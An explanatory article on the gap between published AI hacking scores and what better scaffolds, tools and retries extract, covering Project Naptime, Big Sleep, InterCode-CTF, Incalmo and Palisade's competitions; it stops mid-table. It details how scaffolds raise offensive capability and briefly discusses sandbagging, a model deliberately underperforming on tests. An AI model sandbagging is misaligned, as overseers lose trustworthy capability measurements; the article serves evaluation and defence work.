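# The Elicitation Gap Between Published AI Hacking Scores and What Determined Attackers Can Extract

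## What a capability score measures and what it can miss

The elicitation gap is the difference between the score an AI model gets in a published test and the score someone else could get from the same model with better tools, more attempts or further training. Elicitation means getting a model to perform a task as well as it can. The gap matters in computer security because AI developers such as Google DeepMind and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute test how well new models find and exploit security flaws, and publish the results.

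When a model fails tasks that stand in for a serious attack, its developer can use the low score to argue that the model can't help with one and so needs no extra protections. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out this reasoning for Google DeepMind, along with the main concern about it, that outsiders sometimes get much more out of a model than its makers did. When that happens, the testers may have measured correctly and still drawn the wrong conclusion.

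### How a hacking test works

A language model on its own only reads and writes text. To hack anything, it needs software that passes its commands to a computer, returns the results and keeps notes on what it has tried. Engineers call this software a scaffold or harness, and they call a model that repeatedly acts and responds to the results an agent. Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* says that a test of an agent measures "the harness and the model working together".

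The agent then needs a target, such as a capture-the-flag task (CTF) or a cyber range. A CTF is a self-contained puzzle in which testers hide a string of characters in a deliberately flawed program or machine, and the agent can find the string only by exploiting the flaw. A cyber range is larger, a simulated computer network in which an attack takes many linked steps. The AI Security Institute has a range that imitates a corporate network and takes 32 steps to complete. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) reports that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model was the first to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts.

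Testers also set a token budget, which limits how much text the model may read and write in one attempt, and decide how many attempts count. If they allow several, they may report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. An automatic check, called a verifier, determines whether each attempt worked. For a CTF, the verifier only has to check whether the agent produced the hidden string.

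Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) report a typical capability score in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*. They tested Gemini 2.0 Flash experimental, a Google model that newer ones have long since overtaken, on 50 challenges that an outside firm keeps private, so the model is unlikely to have seen them in training. It solved 11, or 22%, including both of the simplest challenges, 4 of 8 easy ones, 4 of 28 medium ones and 1 of 12 hard ones. It would therefore have scored much higher on a test with a larger share of easy challenges. The score is also imprecise, with a standard error of about six percentage points, because the test had only 50 challenges.

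### A score belongs to a model and a protocol

The test protocol is everything about the test except the model: the prompt, the tools, the number of attempts, the budget and the scoring rule. A score depends on both the model M and the protocol P, so it can be written S(M, P). People leave out the protocol in conversation and say that a model "scores 22%", which causes no problem as long as the protocol stays the same.

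A model's score can change a lot with the scaffold around it. Riegler and colleagues cite a project called AgentFlow in which the same model passed anywhere from about 20% to about 80% of 89 command-line tasks across different scaffolds. For their own experiment, they planted nine bugs in a small C program and tested an open model with 1.2 billion parameters, small enough to run on a laptop. Inside their full pipeline, the system found all nine. Without the hand-built components, the same model found none by the strict test, which required an input that crashed the program, and two by the looser test of pointing to the right line of code.

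This result doesn't show that the model had a hidden ability to find nine bugs. Riegler and colleagues had tuned the pipeline against these same nine bugs, and the results came almost entirely from conventional techniques, namely pattern matching and automated crash testing. The model was credited with one find, which another component had already made. So a rise in S(M, P) may come from the model, the scaffold, or both. The source hardly matters to an attacker, since the bugs are real either way, but a government needs to know it to judge what restricting the model would achieve.

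Some testers standardize P, giving every model the same prompt and budget so that the comparison is fair. But a prompt that suits one model may suit another badly, and the second model's score is then a poor measure of what it could do. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government-backed AI institutes, recommends always scoring answers the same way across models. It allows the prompts and settings that produce the answers to vary when the aim is to find out what a model can do at its best. A ranking of models and a risk assessment may therefore need different scores for the same model.

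A reader needs the test protocol to interpret a score, whichever number testers choose. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) write in *Frontier Lag* that a capability claim without its conditions is "really just a claim about a testing configuration". They audited thousands of published evaluations in medicine, law, coding, education and scientific reasoning, and found that only 21.2% of the full papers on reasoning models stated whether the model's reasoning mode was on. The audit did not cover hacking tests, so the figure shows a general reporting habit, not one specific to security.

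### The gap depends on who is attacking

Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind define elicitation as finding the score that reflects a model's full capabilities, as far as one can reach them with an amount of extra work "comparable to what a motivated bad actor would carry out". The extra work may be better prompting, more inference compute (computing spent on running the trained model) or fine-tuning (further training on chosen data or rewards). The definition sensibly sets a lower standard than the best anyone could ever do, but it doesn't specify who the bad actor is or how much effort is enough.

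Naming the actor makes the definition exact. Let a be a particular attacker, A(a) the set of protocols that a can afford, and P₀ the protocol behind the published score. Then

gap for attacker a = (the highest S(M, P) over all P in A(a)) − S(M, P₀)

Both sides of the comparison must use the same tasks and the same check on whether a single attempt succeeded. Otherwise, an attacker could appear to improve by switching to easier tasks. "Afford" has to cover know-how as well as money. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists three ways in which malicious actors differ: their technical skill at elicitation, their expertise in the subject, and the computing power they can get. Fine-tuning strictly speaking produces a different model, but the formula can include it if the extra training counts as one more thing the attacker does to M and pays for.

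A model's elicitation gap depends on the attacker. In a hypothetical example, a laboratory reports a score of 0.30. A state agency with its own engineers and a large computing budget could get 0.70 from the same model, a gap of 40 points. A lone criminal with an ordinary subscription and a free scaffold might manage only 0.25, a gap of minus 5 points. The gap can be negative because a well-funded laboratory can outspend a petty criminal and switch off protections that the criminal can't. An attacker who can do everything another attacker can do has a gap at least as large.

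European rules have moved toward the same idea. The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which developers of the most capable general-purpose models can sign, asks them to match the elicitation abilities of the misuse actors relevant to each risk. It also describes one attacker in detail, a team of roughly ten experienced security professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on a single operation. The Code uses that profile for protecting developers' own systems from theft rather than for elicitation, but it shows how concretely an attacker could be specified. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which compares developers against the Code, lists flexible token limits among the adjustments they report for hacking tests.

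The formula also shows that a published score, by itself, is a lower bound on the model's ability under the test's own conditions, because a genuine success proves that the model can do the task there. A failure proves much less. *Safety Cases* (2024), a paper on how developers might argue that a system is safe, explains that developers only need to watch a model succeed to show that it has a dangerous ability, but a model that lacks the ability can look the same as one that does not reveal it.

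A score can be too high to serve even as a lower bound. Models sometimes find the answers online or come across solution files that testers left in the test environment. Testers can also inflate a score by adjusting their prompts on the same tasks that they use for the final result. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation, and recommends tuning on one set of tasks and reporting on another. The lower bound also applies only under the test's own conditions, so success on an isolated puzzle does not set a lower bound on success against a company whose staff are watching the network.

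### Why a model might score low

Suppose a model scores close to zero. There are three quite different explanations, and the score alone does not distinguish them.

A model may score low because the test protocol is too restrictive. The token budget might run out halfway, the model might have no way to run its own code, or the instructions might omit something the verifier checks. For example, if a task asks for a script without saying where to save it, but the verifier looks in only one folder, the agent can fail even with a good script. Anthropic advises that when a leading model fails all 100 of its attempts at a task, the task is most likely broken. The company hosting a model can also lower its score by serving a degraded version.

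A model may also be able to do a task but not do it. Developers add refusals, filters and account checks to released models to prevent misuse, and a tester who runs into these safeguards measures them rather than the model's ability. *FUSE* (2026), an evaluation framework applied mainly to chemical and biological questions, with a smaller pilot on hacking, found that some providers silently filter replies. Its measure of this filtering ranged from 0 to 78.6% across the models tested, enough to make it hard to tell from a service's replies what the model itself could produce. The EU Code therefore calls for evaluation teams to have access to the version of a model with the fewest safety measures, and enough engineering time to find refusals and software bugs that artificially lower scores.

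Refusals also hinder attackers who use the model through the developer's website much more than attackers who hold a copy of it, because, as Shah and colleagues note, fine-tuning easily removes current safeguards.

A more troubling version of the same problem is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability on a test. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) proves, within a formal model of testing, that an examinee can behave exactly like an agent that lacks the ability in question. Concluding from test behavior alone that a model cannot do something therefore assumes that the model cooperated. The theorem shows that sandbagging of this kind is possible in principle, but it is not evidence that any particular low score resulted from it.

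Finally, the model may lack the ability to do the task. This seems to be the case for the 1.2-billion-parameter model once it had lost its hand-built pipeline. Its attempts to crash the program included placeholder text and commands that broke off in the middle, and it labeled only one bug correctly. These failed attempts are convincing evidence of a lack of ability, whereas the score of zero alone could equally have come from too small a budget or from refusal. This is a good reason to read transcripts of failed runs.

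Testers can narrow down the cause of a low score by changing one thing at a time. If the score rises with a bigger budget or better tools, the original protocol was holding it down. If it rises on a version of the model without safeguards, refusals were holding it down. If no change raises it, a real lack of ability becomes more likely, though not certain. Several causes can also combine. Gringras and Salahshoor calculate that nine test settings that each preserve 90% of a model's performance together leave only 39% (0.9 to the ninth power). At 95% each, 63% remains. This assumes that the settings act independently, which they admit is a simplification, since a good scaffold may partly make up for a small budget. Still, several limits that are each reasonable could together make a strong model score as mediocre.

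### The size of a gap depends on the unit

People report gaps as ratios ("five times better") or as differences in percentage points, and the same results can rank in opposite orders depending on the measure.

| Reported score | Best score | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.00 | 20-fold | 95 points |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 2-fold | 50 points |
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 5-fold | 4 points |
| 0 | 1.00 | undefined | 100 points |

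The first two rows both end at a perfect score, but one is a twentyfold gain and the other a doubling because they started from different scores. The third row has a higher ratio than the second but a tiny gain in points. The fourth row, like the nine planted bugs, has no ratio because its starting score was zero.

Ratios are also limited because a score cannot pass 1.00. A model that starts at 0.50 can never show more than a doubling, however much its testers missed. On the Gemini test, a score of 11 out of 50 could rise at most about 4.5-fold. The score on the hard challenges alone, 1 out of 12, could rise twelvefold, while the score on the two simplest could not rise at all. A large multiple is therefore possible only where the first score was very low, and this applies to the best-known figure in the field, the gain of up to twentyfold that Google researchers reported from their Project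 Naptime. Differences in points can understate gains at the low end. A move from 0 to 0.05 looks trivial, but an attacker who can retry many times may care more about that step than about the one from 0.50 to 1.00.

The gap can also be expressed in a third unit, the increase in training compute that would produce the same improvement. The AI Security Institute cites research in which elicitation improved models by as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would have. This comparison is useful for thinking about time, because it suggests that good elicitation can make a current model perform like a later generation. But the estimate comes from research on elicitation in general and does not convert into points on any particular hacking test. The safest report gives the two scores, the number of tasks and both protocols, so that readers can calculate the ratio or the difference,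 which they cannot do from a compute multiple alone.

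## How Project Naptime raised scores on a vulnerability benchmark

The best-known elicitation gain, the twentyfold one, was measured on a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule) that Meta published in April 2024. *CYBERSECEVAL 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2024) introduced the benchmark to track how well language models exploit software flaws. Its generators produce programs of about 100 lines, each with a security flaw. The model has to read a program and supply an input that triggers the flaw.

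Much of this design was good. Most of the programs are randomly generated, so a model can't have memorized the answers. Each of these programs comes with a working solution, hidden from the model, which shows that it can be solved. A computer runs the model's input and records what happens, so nobody has to judge whether a vague explanation of a bug is correct.

In the benchmark's buffer overflow tests, a program copies the model's input into a block of memory, and input too long for the block overwrites a value stored nearby. A model earns 0.5 for changing that value and 1.0 for changing it to something the program accepts. Another group of the benchmark's tests, which Google's researchers later called advanced memory corruption, covers a wider mix of flaws and gives no partial credit.

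Models did badly on both. On buffer overflows, GPT-4 Turbo, one of OpenAI's strongest models at the time, averaged 0.05. None of the nine other models reached 0.03, according to the per-model scores on Hugging Face. Bhatt and colleagues concluded that language models "aren't likely to disrupt cyber exploitation attack and defense in their present states", but they expected scores to rise as models got better at coding.

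The test behind these scores was very restrictive. Bhatt and colleagues at Meta gave the model the whole source file and told it to reply only with an answer in JSON, a rigid data format. The model couldn't write out its reasoning, run the program or find out whether its input had worked. The researchers used GPT-4 Turbo because the original GPT-4 didn't support the JSON output they needed.

### What Project Zero changed

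In June 2024, Glazunov and Brand published a response. They work at Project Zero, a Google team that looks for unknown flaws in widely used software. Since mid-2023 they had been building Naptime, a framework for using language models in that research.

They objected that security research is iterative. A researcher guesses where a flaw might be, tries something, sees what went wrong and tries again. If a test doesn't allow this, they argued, a real jump in ability could go unnoticed.

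Glazunov and Brand set out five principles for a better test. Models should have room to reason at length, which Meta's answer-only format prevented. They should be able to interact with the program so they can correct near misses. They should have specialized tools like those human researchers use. An automatic check should establish with certainty whether a solution works. Finally, the system should make several independent attempts at each task. Glazunov and Brand had hoped a model would consider several ideas within one attempt, but found this very inefficient.

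Naptime puts these principles into practice with four tools. They did not all matter equally on Meta's puzzles.

The code browser lets the model look up a function and see where the rest of the program uses it. Meta had already given the model the whole file, so this added little. Glazunov and Brand designed it for large programs and call it excessive for ones this small.

The Python tool lets the model run short scripts to do exact arithmetic and construct precise inputs. With Meta's prompt, the model had to do the arithmetic without running code and write the result directly.

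The debugger runs the target program on an input the model chooses, and can pause the program to show what is in memory. This is probably the biggest addition, since Meta's protocol gave the model no feedback.

The model uses the reporter to signal that it has finished, which triggers the automatic check, or that it is giving up. Meta's benchmark already had an automatic check but used it only to grade the final answer. Naptime builds the check into the system, so it can discard failed attempts and keep a successful one.

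Glazunov and Brand published a log that illustrates the difference feedback makes. Under Meta's prompt, GPT-4 made a single guess, in a format the program would have rejected. With Naptime, its first input was also in the wrong format, but the model saw the error message, worked out that it had left out a number the program expected first, and triggered the flaw on its next try.

### The buffer overflow scores

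Glazunov and Brand first reran Meta's original prompt to check that they could reproduce its results. They then compared that prompt with Naptime, allowing each 1, 10 or 20 attempts per puzzle and keeping the best result. GPT-4 Turbo scored as follows:

| Protocol | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's prompt | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| Naptime | 0.71 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The reported twentyfold gain is the increase from 0.05 in Meta's paper to 1.00 in the bottom row. It combines the effects of tools and extra attempts, since Meta's figure is for single answers without tools and Naptime needed ten attempts to reach a perfect score. The gain is fiftyfold when measured from the 0.02 that Glazunov and Brand found in their own baseline test, and fivefold when the baseline and Naptime each get 20 attempts.

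Repeated attempts with Meta's prompt raised the score from 0.02 to 0.20, a gain of 18 points. Naptime with a single attempt raised it from 0.02 to 0.71, a gain of 69 points. Together they raised it to 1.00, a gain of 98 points, which is 11 more than the separate gains combined. The contribution of repetition therefore depends on the setup. It added 18 points to Meta's prompt and 29 to Naptime, and might have added more to Naptime if the scale didn't stop at 1.00.

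Even the 18 points overstate how much repetition helped. All the successes with Meta's prompt earned half marks, which a model could get by producing an input whose length happened to fall in a narrow range. A score of 0.20 therefore means that after 20 attempts GPT-4 Turbo had half-solved about 40% of the puzzles and fully solved none. Glazunov and Brand expected the score from this approach to level off at around 0.50 however many attempts they allowed.

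Retrying helped Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from the same period, even less. With Meta's prompt, its score rose only from 0.01 on one attempt to 0.02 on twenty, because its answers varied less than those of the GPT models and retrying mostly repeated the same mistake. With Naptime, it scored 0.40 on one attempt and 0.99 on twenty. A later section covers the mathematics of repeated attempts, which depends heavily on how much the attempts differ.

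An "attempt" also involves different amounts of work in the two rows: one reply with Meta's prompt, but up to 16 steps with Naptime. Comparing similar numbers of replies probably means setting Naptime's 0.71 on one attempt against the 0.20 that Meta's prompt scored with 20 attempts. That still leaves a gap of 0.51, although Naptime's steps are likely to involve more text.

A bigger limitation is that the 69 points reflect the combined effect of letting the model reason, giving it tools and letting it see results. Glazunov and Brand didn't report a run in which the model could reason out loud without tools, so it isn't possible to tell how much of the gain would have come from reasoning alone. This matters for the attacker in the formula, because anyone can ask a model to reason, but building a framework like Naptime takes skilled engineers.

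### The memory corruption scores

Glazunov and Brand's second headline figure, a rise in the top score on the advanced memory corruption tests from 0.24 to 0.76, compares two different models. Mistral Small scored the 0.24 (0.236 in the data on Hugging Face), and GPT-4 Turbo scored the 0.76 with Naptime. In Meta's results, GPT-4 Turbo had scored only 0.16. Glazunov and Brand never reported a Naptime score for Mistral Small because they had trouble getting the multi-step setup to work reliably through Mistral's service.

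The claimed 52-point gain is accurate as an improvement in the best score anyone had achieved, which is how Project Naptime presents it. It doesn't measure an elicitation gap, which requires comparing scores from the same model. GPT-4 Turbo's own score rose by 60 points, from 0.16 to 0.76.

However, some of those 60 points came from changing the test. To get more consistent results, Glazunov and Brand added AddressSanitizer, a tool that stops a program as soon as it misuses memory. Without it, a program can sometimes keep running after its memory is corrupted, and the original check would count the attempt as a failure. With AddressSanitizer added and Meta's prompt unchanged, GPT-4 Turbo's score on one attempt doubled from 0.16 to 0.32, although the model was no better at the task.

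The detector may also have made some puzzles easier. In the published log, the program was meant to be solved only when a neighboring piece of memory contained a particular string. The Naptime run counted as a success earlier, when the detector caught the program writing past the end of its memory. The model did find a real flaw, but fully exploiting it would have taken more work. Either way, 0.32 is the fair baseline for measuring Naptime's effect, because Naptime used the detector too.

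While reviewing the results, Glazunov and Brand noticed that many of the generated programs contained a helper function that was written to halt the program on an unexpected character. The function often read the model's input directly, so a model could get full marks by crashing the program with badly formed input, without triggering the intended flaw. They removed the halt and reran all the tests. GPT-4 Turbo's scores, all with the crash detector, were as follows.

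| Puzzles and protocol | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original puzzles, Meta's prompt | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Original puzzles, Naptime | 0.36 | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| Corrected puzzles, Meta's prompt | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Corrected puzzles, Naptime | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.55 |

When GPT-4 Turbo had 20 attempts at the corrected puzzles both with and without Naptime, Naptime raised its score from 0.32 to 0.55. This gain of 23 points, or about 1.7-fold, is substantial but much smaller than the headline gain of 52 points, or threefold.

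The loophole in the puzzles had also helped Naptime more than it helped Meta's plain prompt. Removing it lowered Naptime's score at 20 attempts by 21 points and the plain prompt's by only 10. One plausible reason is that an agent that can run the program and see what happens is more likely to stumble on an easy crash. The effect also varied by model. Gemini 1.5 Pro with Naptime lost only 2 points, from 0.60 to 0.58, and moved ahead of GPT-4 Turbo into first place.

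A single Naptime attempt produced most of the gain on buffer overflows, but on the corrected puzzles it raised the score only from 0.26 to 0.32. Two of the four models did slightly worse with it than with Meta's prompt and the detector. Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 0.27 to 0.22, and the older GPT-3.5 Turbo from 0.22 to 0.19. Repeating Meta's prompt also soon stopped helping, with no improvement between ten attempts and twenty. Most of the gain appeared only when models had both the tools and several fresh starts. I would therefore be wary of any rule of thumb about the value of tools that comes from one type of task.

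None of these scores is an upper limit, since Glazunov and Brand weren't trying to get the best possible result on this benchmark and didn't search hard for the best settings. When they raised the limit from 16 steps to 32, Gemini 1.5 Pro's score with 20 attempts rose from 0.60 to 0.76. With 40 attempts and the 16-step limit, it scored 0.68. Both results are for the original puzzles, which contain the loophole, but Gemini 1.5 Pro seems to have relied on it very little.

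### One sentence in the prompt

Weaker models at first gained little from Naptime on the buffer overflow tests. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.19 with 20 attempts at Meta's prompt and 0.21 with 20 attempts in Naptime. Gemini 1.5 Flash, which is smaller and cheaper than Gemini 1.5 Pro, scored 0.26 with Naptime, compared with 0.99 for Pro.

Glazunov and Brand read the logs and found that the smaller models seemed not to understand what they were supposed to do. Meta's prompt never mentioned that solving the puzzle meant exploiting a flaw, and at first neither did Naptime's. Glazunov and Brand added one sentence telling the model to find a vulnerability and use it to make the program print a score of 1.0. Gemini 1.5 Flash's score rose from 0.26 to as high as 0.72. They expected GPT-3.5 Turbo to improve similarly but didn't report testing it.

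It is debatable whether this sentence is elicitation or a hint. An attacker knows that the goal is to exploit something and would say so, which makes 0.72 the more realistic figure. But the model also learned from the sentence that there was a flaw to find, which an attacker looking at real software doesn't know. A milder worry is that the researchers changed the prompt after seeing how models did on the same puzzles they then reported results on, though the sentence is so general that it probably didn't tune the model to those puzzles.

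Some of the small models' weakness was real. To use Naptime, a model must request source code, write valid Python, run the program and report back, while keeping track of the task. Glazunov and Brand found that smaller models struggled to do this reliably in one attempt. A simpler framework might suit them better, but it would be less useful on real software.

### How far the puzzles are from real hacking

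A month after the Naptime post, Meta acknowledged in *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) that its exploitation scores came from a single prompt without worked examples, and that Naptime had shown tools could improve them. Meta left that work for later and tested its new Llama 3 405B with the plain prompt. The model beat GPT-4 Turbo by 22%, but Meta did not consider this a breakthrough.

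Wan and colleagues also argued that finding flaws in real software takes several steps of reasoning with feedback from analysis tools, and that current models could not do this. With Naptime, models had just done something similar on toy programs. In the summer of 2024 it was still unclear whether they could do it on real programs, and Project Zero was nearly as cautious about this as Meta.

Glazunov and Brand wrote that substantial progress was still needed before such tools would have a meaningful effect on security researchers' daily work. They compared solving Meta's puzzles to targeted fuzzing, in which a program feeds another program huge numbers of varied inputs to see which break it. Every puzzle contains a flaw that the model can reach by typing an input on the command line, whereas much of real research consists of deciding where to look in a large system and working out what an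 attacker could control.

Meta and Google's Project Zero disagreed less about the danger than their scores suggest. Meta may well have been right that the models of April 2024 weren't going to disrupt hacking, but its scores were poor evidence for this, because models that scored close to zero could get close to full marks on the same buffer overflow puzzles under a different protocol.

### What Big Sleep has found

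Naptime soon became Big Sleep, a joint project of Project Zero and Google DeepMind. In autumn 2024, Google Project Zero (2024) announced the agent's first discovery in real software, an exploitable memory flaw in the SQLite database engine. The developers fixed it the day they received the report, before it appeared in an official release. The team believed this was the first public case of an AI agent finding a previously unknown, exploitable memory flaw in widely used software.

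The model was Gemini 1.5 Pro, the same one that scored 0.01 on Meta's buffer overflow prompt, but the team had narrowed the problem for it. They chose SQLite, collected recent changes to its code and discarded the trivial ones. For each change, they gave the agent the description and the altered lines and asked whether any related problem remained. Starting from a known change removes much of the uncertainty that Glazunov and Brand had described. Many human attackers also work this way, looking for flaws similar to ones that have already been fixed.

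The team then fuzzed for 150 CPU-hours without finding the flaw. This makes the discovery more impressive, though the team admitted that its fuzzer isn't well suited to database queries and thought that one built for the specific target would probably be at least as effective as its agent. The announcement describes a successful run without counting the unsuccessful ones, so it proves that the agent could find such a flaw but gives no success rate to compare with the benchmark scores.

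In July 2025 Google reported that it had combined threat intelligence with Big Sleep to find a critical SQLite flaw that only attackers knew about and were about to use (Joyce, 2025, *Cloud CISO Perspectives*). The developers fixed it first. The Record's *Google says ‘Big Sleep’ AI tool found bug hackers planned to use* identifies the flaw as CVE-2025-6965. Outsiders can't easily assess the claim because Google declined to explain how it had foiled the attack, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Says AI Agent Thwarted Exploitation of Critical Vulnerability*. It also isn't clear how much the intelligence narrowed the search.

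Soon afterwards Google said Big Sleep had reported its first 20 vulnerabilities, mostly in open-source software such as the video library FFmpeg and the image editor ImageMagick. Techzine's *Google’s AI Big Sleep discovers twenty new security vulnerabilities in open source* notes that Google withheld the details at first, as is normal while developers prepare fixes.

By 2026 this kind of work was routine for Google's Chrome browser. Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) reports that Big Sleep found flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine and graphics code in 2025. Big Sleep and CodeMender, another Google security tool, now check new code changes every 24 hours. In May 2026 these checks kept more than 20 vulnerabilities from reaching users.

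The same post reports 1,072 security fixes across two Chrome releases, more than in the previous 23 combined. That total includes flaws that outside researchers reported, so Big Sleep did not find all of them. In early 2026, Chrome's security team also built a separate agent system around Gemini, which found a flaw that had been in the browser for more than 13 years. The system goes over the code several times, because a model doesn't find the same things on every run, and uses a second agent to criticize the first one's findings.

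## What better scaffolds have added since Naptime

Naptime let the models of 2024 do things that Meta's test had not allowed, mainly run a program and see what happened. Models have since become much better at working alone, so scaffolds may not add as much now. That depends on what each part is for. Some parts give a model access that it needs however capable it is, such as a connection to the machine it is supposed to attack. Other parts make up for a weakness, such as losing track of a plan, and better models may not need them.

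### What a scaffold does during a task

A scaffold's most basic job is to run the model's commands. This often fails with weaker models, which mix the command with explanation or get the syntax wrong. Many scaffolds therefore require a fixed reply format, or offer a short menu of actions and write the commands themselves.

The model keeps no memory from one reply to the next, so the scaffold also resends the history every time. One command can return thousands of lines, and the history soon grows too long for the model's input, or long enough to hide the useful parts. The scaffold can cut long outputs, use a model to summarize them, or keep a separate record of facts, such as which machines the agent has found.

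For longer jobs, a scaffold can divide the work among several agents. *Cochise* (Happe and Cito, 2026) describes a 630-line program for studying hacking agents that works this way. A planner keeps a written task list, chooses the next task and hands it to a new executor. The executor runs commands until it finishes, returns a short summary and is discarded. This keeps the clutter from one task, and most of its mistakes, out of the next, but the planner has to piece everything together from summaries.

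### InterCode-CTF and the rise to 95%

InterCode-CTF is a set of 100 puzzles from picoCTF, a hacking practice site for high-school students. People who argue that tests underrate models often cite its rising scores. Google DeepMind reported 29% in March 2024. An agent called EnIGMA reached 72% in September, and Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI abilities, reached 95% in December. *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) gives the details behind these figures and an earlier score from the benchmark's creators.

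| Team | Model | Solved | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| InterCode's creators, 2023 | GPT-4 | 40 of 100 | 40% |
| Google DeepMind, March 2024 | Gemini 1.0 | 24 of 81 | 29% |
| EnIGMA, September 2024 | not named in the comparison | 72 of 100 | 72% |
| Palisade, December 2024 | GPT-4o, with o1-preview for planning | 81 of 85 | 95% |

Both the model and the set of puzzles changed from row to row. Palisade dropped 15 puzzles, most of which needed web pages that no longer worked. When Palisade reran GPT-4 with an agent like the original one, GPT-4 solved 40 of the remaining 85 puzzles, the same number that InterCode had reported out of 100. The score rose from 40% to 47% with no gain in ability. If EnIGMA also failed all 15 of the dropped puzzles, its 72 solutions would score 85% on Palisade's list, and Palisade's lead would shrink from 23 points to about 11.

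Comparing agents that all use GPT-4o isolates the effect of the scaffold. With InterCode's original type of agent, GPT-4o solved 26 of the 85 puzzles on one attempt and 43 with ten attempts. With Palisade's agent and five attempts, it solved 79. Using o1-preview, a newer model, for the planning added only two more. The newer model therefore explains very little of Palisade's own gain, but the same conclusion can't be drawn about the full rise from 29%, which started with a different company's model.

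Palisade's changes were simple, and the whole effort took about five weeks. The original agent saw only its last five commands, with each output cut to 500 characters, and had ten turns. Some agents found the hidden string but ran out of turns before submitting it. Palisade kept the full history, allowed outputs of 3,500 characters and eventually gave the agent 30 turns. It installed the tools the model kept trying to use and required replies in a strict format. It also had the model write a thought before each command, a method known as ReAct, which Turtayev and colleagues consider their most important improvement.

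They then removed one part of the finished agent at a time. The full agent solved 81 puzzles, compared with 78 without the planning step, 78 without the extra tools, and 77 when limited to ten turns again. Removing the strict reply format caused the largest drop, to 73. No single removal came close to undoing the gain, probably because the remaining parts partly make up for the missing one. For example, a model that lacks a ready-made tool can often write a short script instead. Turtayev and colleagues didn't remove ReAct or the repeated attempts in this experiment, so it doesn't show how much those two contributed.

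Memorization may also account for some of the agent's score. The agent sometimes submitted the answer to a different puzzle, which suggests that some of the answers were in its training data. When the researchers asked it to submit answers without solving anything, it got nine right, seven of them within two turns. Even if all nine were among the 81 puzzles it solved, excluding them leaves 72 solved out of 76. The test wouldn't catch a solution that the model had partly memorized and could complete only while working on the puzzle. But GPT-4o had the same training data when it solved 26 puzzles as when it solved 79, so memorization is unlikely to explain most of the difference.

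EnIGMA's main idea was to let the model use interactive programs. An ordinary command runs, prints its result and ends, but a program such as a debugger stays open and waits for more input, which can leave a simple agent stuck. EnIGMA credited this design for its 72%. Palisade banned interactive programs and still solved more puzzles, so high-school puzzles evidently don't require them, though harder targets may.

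### Attacks that cross a whole network

An attack on a company network strains a model's memory more than a puzzle that takes a few turns, because something the agent learns on one machine may matter only much later, on another. *Incalmo* (Singer, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) tested such attacks on 40 simulated networks of 22 to 50 machines, and counted a network as a success if the system reached at least one important machine or data set in five tries.

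The best existing setup the researchers found was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 with a command line and a prompt they had written with an expert. It succeeded on 3 of the 40 networks. To find out why it failed on most of them, the researchers read the logs from a smaller group of networks. Depending on the model and network, between 47% and 90% of this setup's actions were irrelevant to the goal. When models did choose a relevant task, they often got the commands wrong. Old output also piled up. In one run the history reached 54,000 tokens after 108 commands, and a single command had added more than 30,000 characters of file names.

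Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 3.5, working with standard tools, explored its own machine, concluded that the environment was too restricted and stopped without ever looking at the target network.

Incalmo is a scaffold that handles most of the detail for the model. The model chooses among five broad tasks, such as scanning a network or searching a machine for information, and conventional software carries out the task. A database stores what the system has learned about the network, and another service works out which routes are open. The model can query both as needed, so its history stays short.

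With Incalmo, the same Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 37 of the 40 networks, including 28 where it succeeded in all five tries. Successful attacks took 12 to 54 minutes and cost at most $15. The model obtained every important asset on only nine networks, in some cases because it stopped after getting one.

Singer and colleagues also tested Incalmo with parts removed, using ten models on ten networks. When they replaced the five broad tasks with 19 narrower ones, no model succeeded on any network. When they kept the broad tasks but cut off the model's access to the database and route service, models succeeded on one to five fewer networks. Model size mattered less than the scaffold. Small models with Incalmo succeeded on nine of the ten networks, while larger models without it succeeded on two.

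The jump from 3 to 37 is a real gain for anyone who has Incalmo, but most of it isn't evidence of hidden hacking skill in Claude. Incalmo includes a library of working attacks on known flaws, and the model only has to decide when to use them. The researchers replaced the conventional software with Claude Sonnet 3.5 agents in three networks. The system failed in all three when the agents handled all five tasks, but could succeed when they handled only one, depending on the task. The networks also had no defenders and only known vulnerabilities.

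### Palisade's hacking competitions

In both of these projects, a single team improved its own scaffold. In March 2025 Palisade instead let outside teams compete against one another, and against people, to get the most out of AI. Petrov and Volkov (2025), in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, report on two events, which they see as a model for regular testing.

The first, AI vs. Humans, lasted 48 hours and had 20 challenges and $7,500 in prizes. The organizers had picked challenges that they expected Palisade's own agent to solve about half the time. Four of the seven AI agents solved 19 of the 20. The best came 20th, in the top 5% of the 403 registered teams and the top 13% of the 158 that solved at least one challenge. The AI agents were about as fast as the best human teams, which told Palisade that they had years of competition experience.

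Cyber Apocalypse, a week later, was much larger and harder, with 62 challenges and 8,129 registered teams. Three agents entered both events.

| Agent | AI vs. Humans | Cyber Apocalypse |
|---|---|---|
| CAI, by the company Alias Robotics | 19 of 20, 20th | 20 of 62, 859th |
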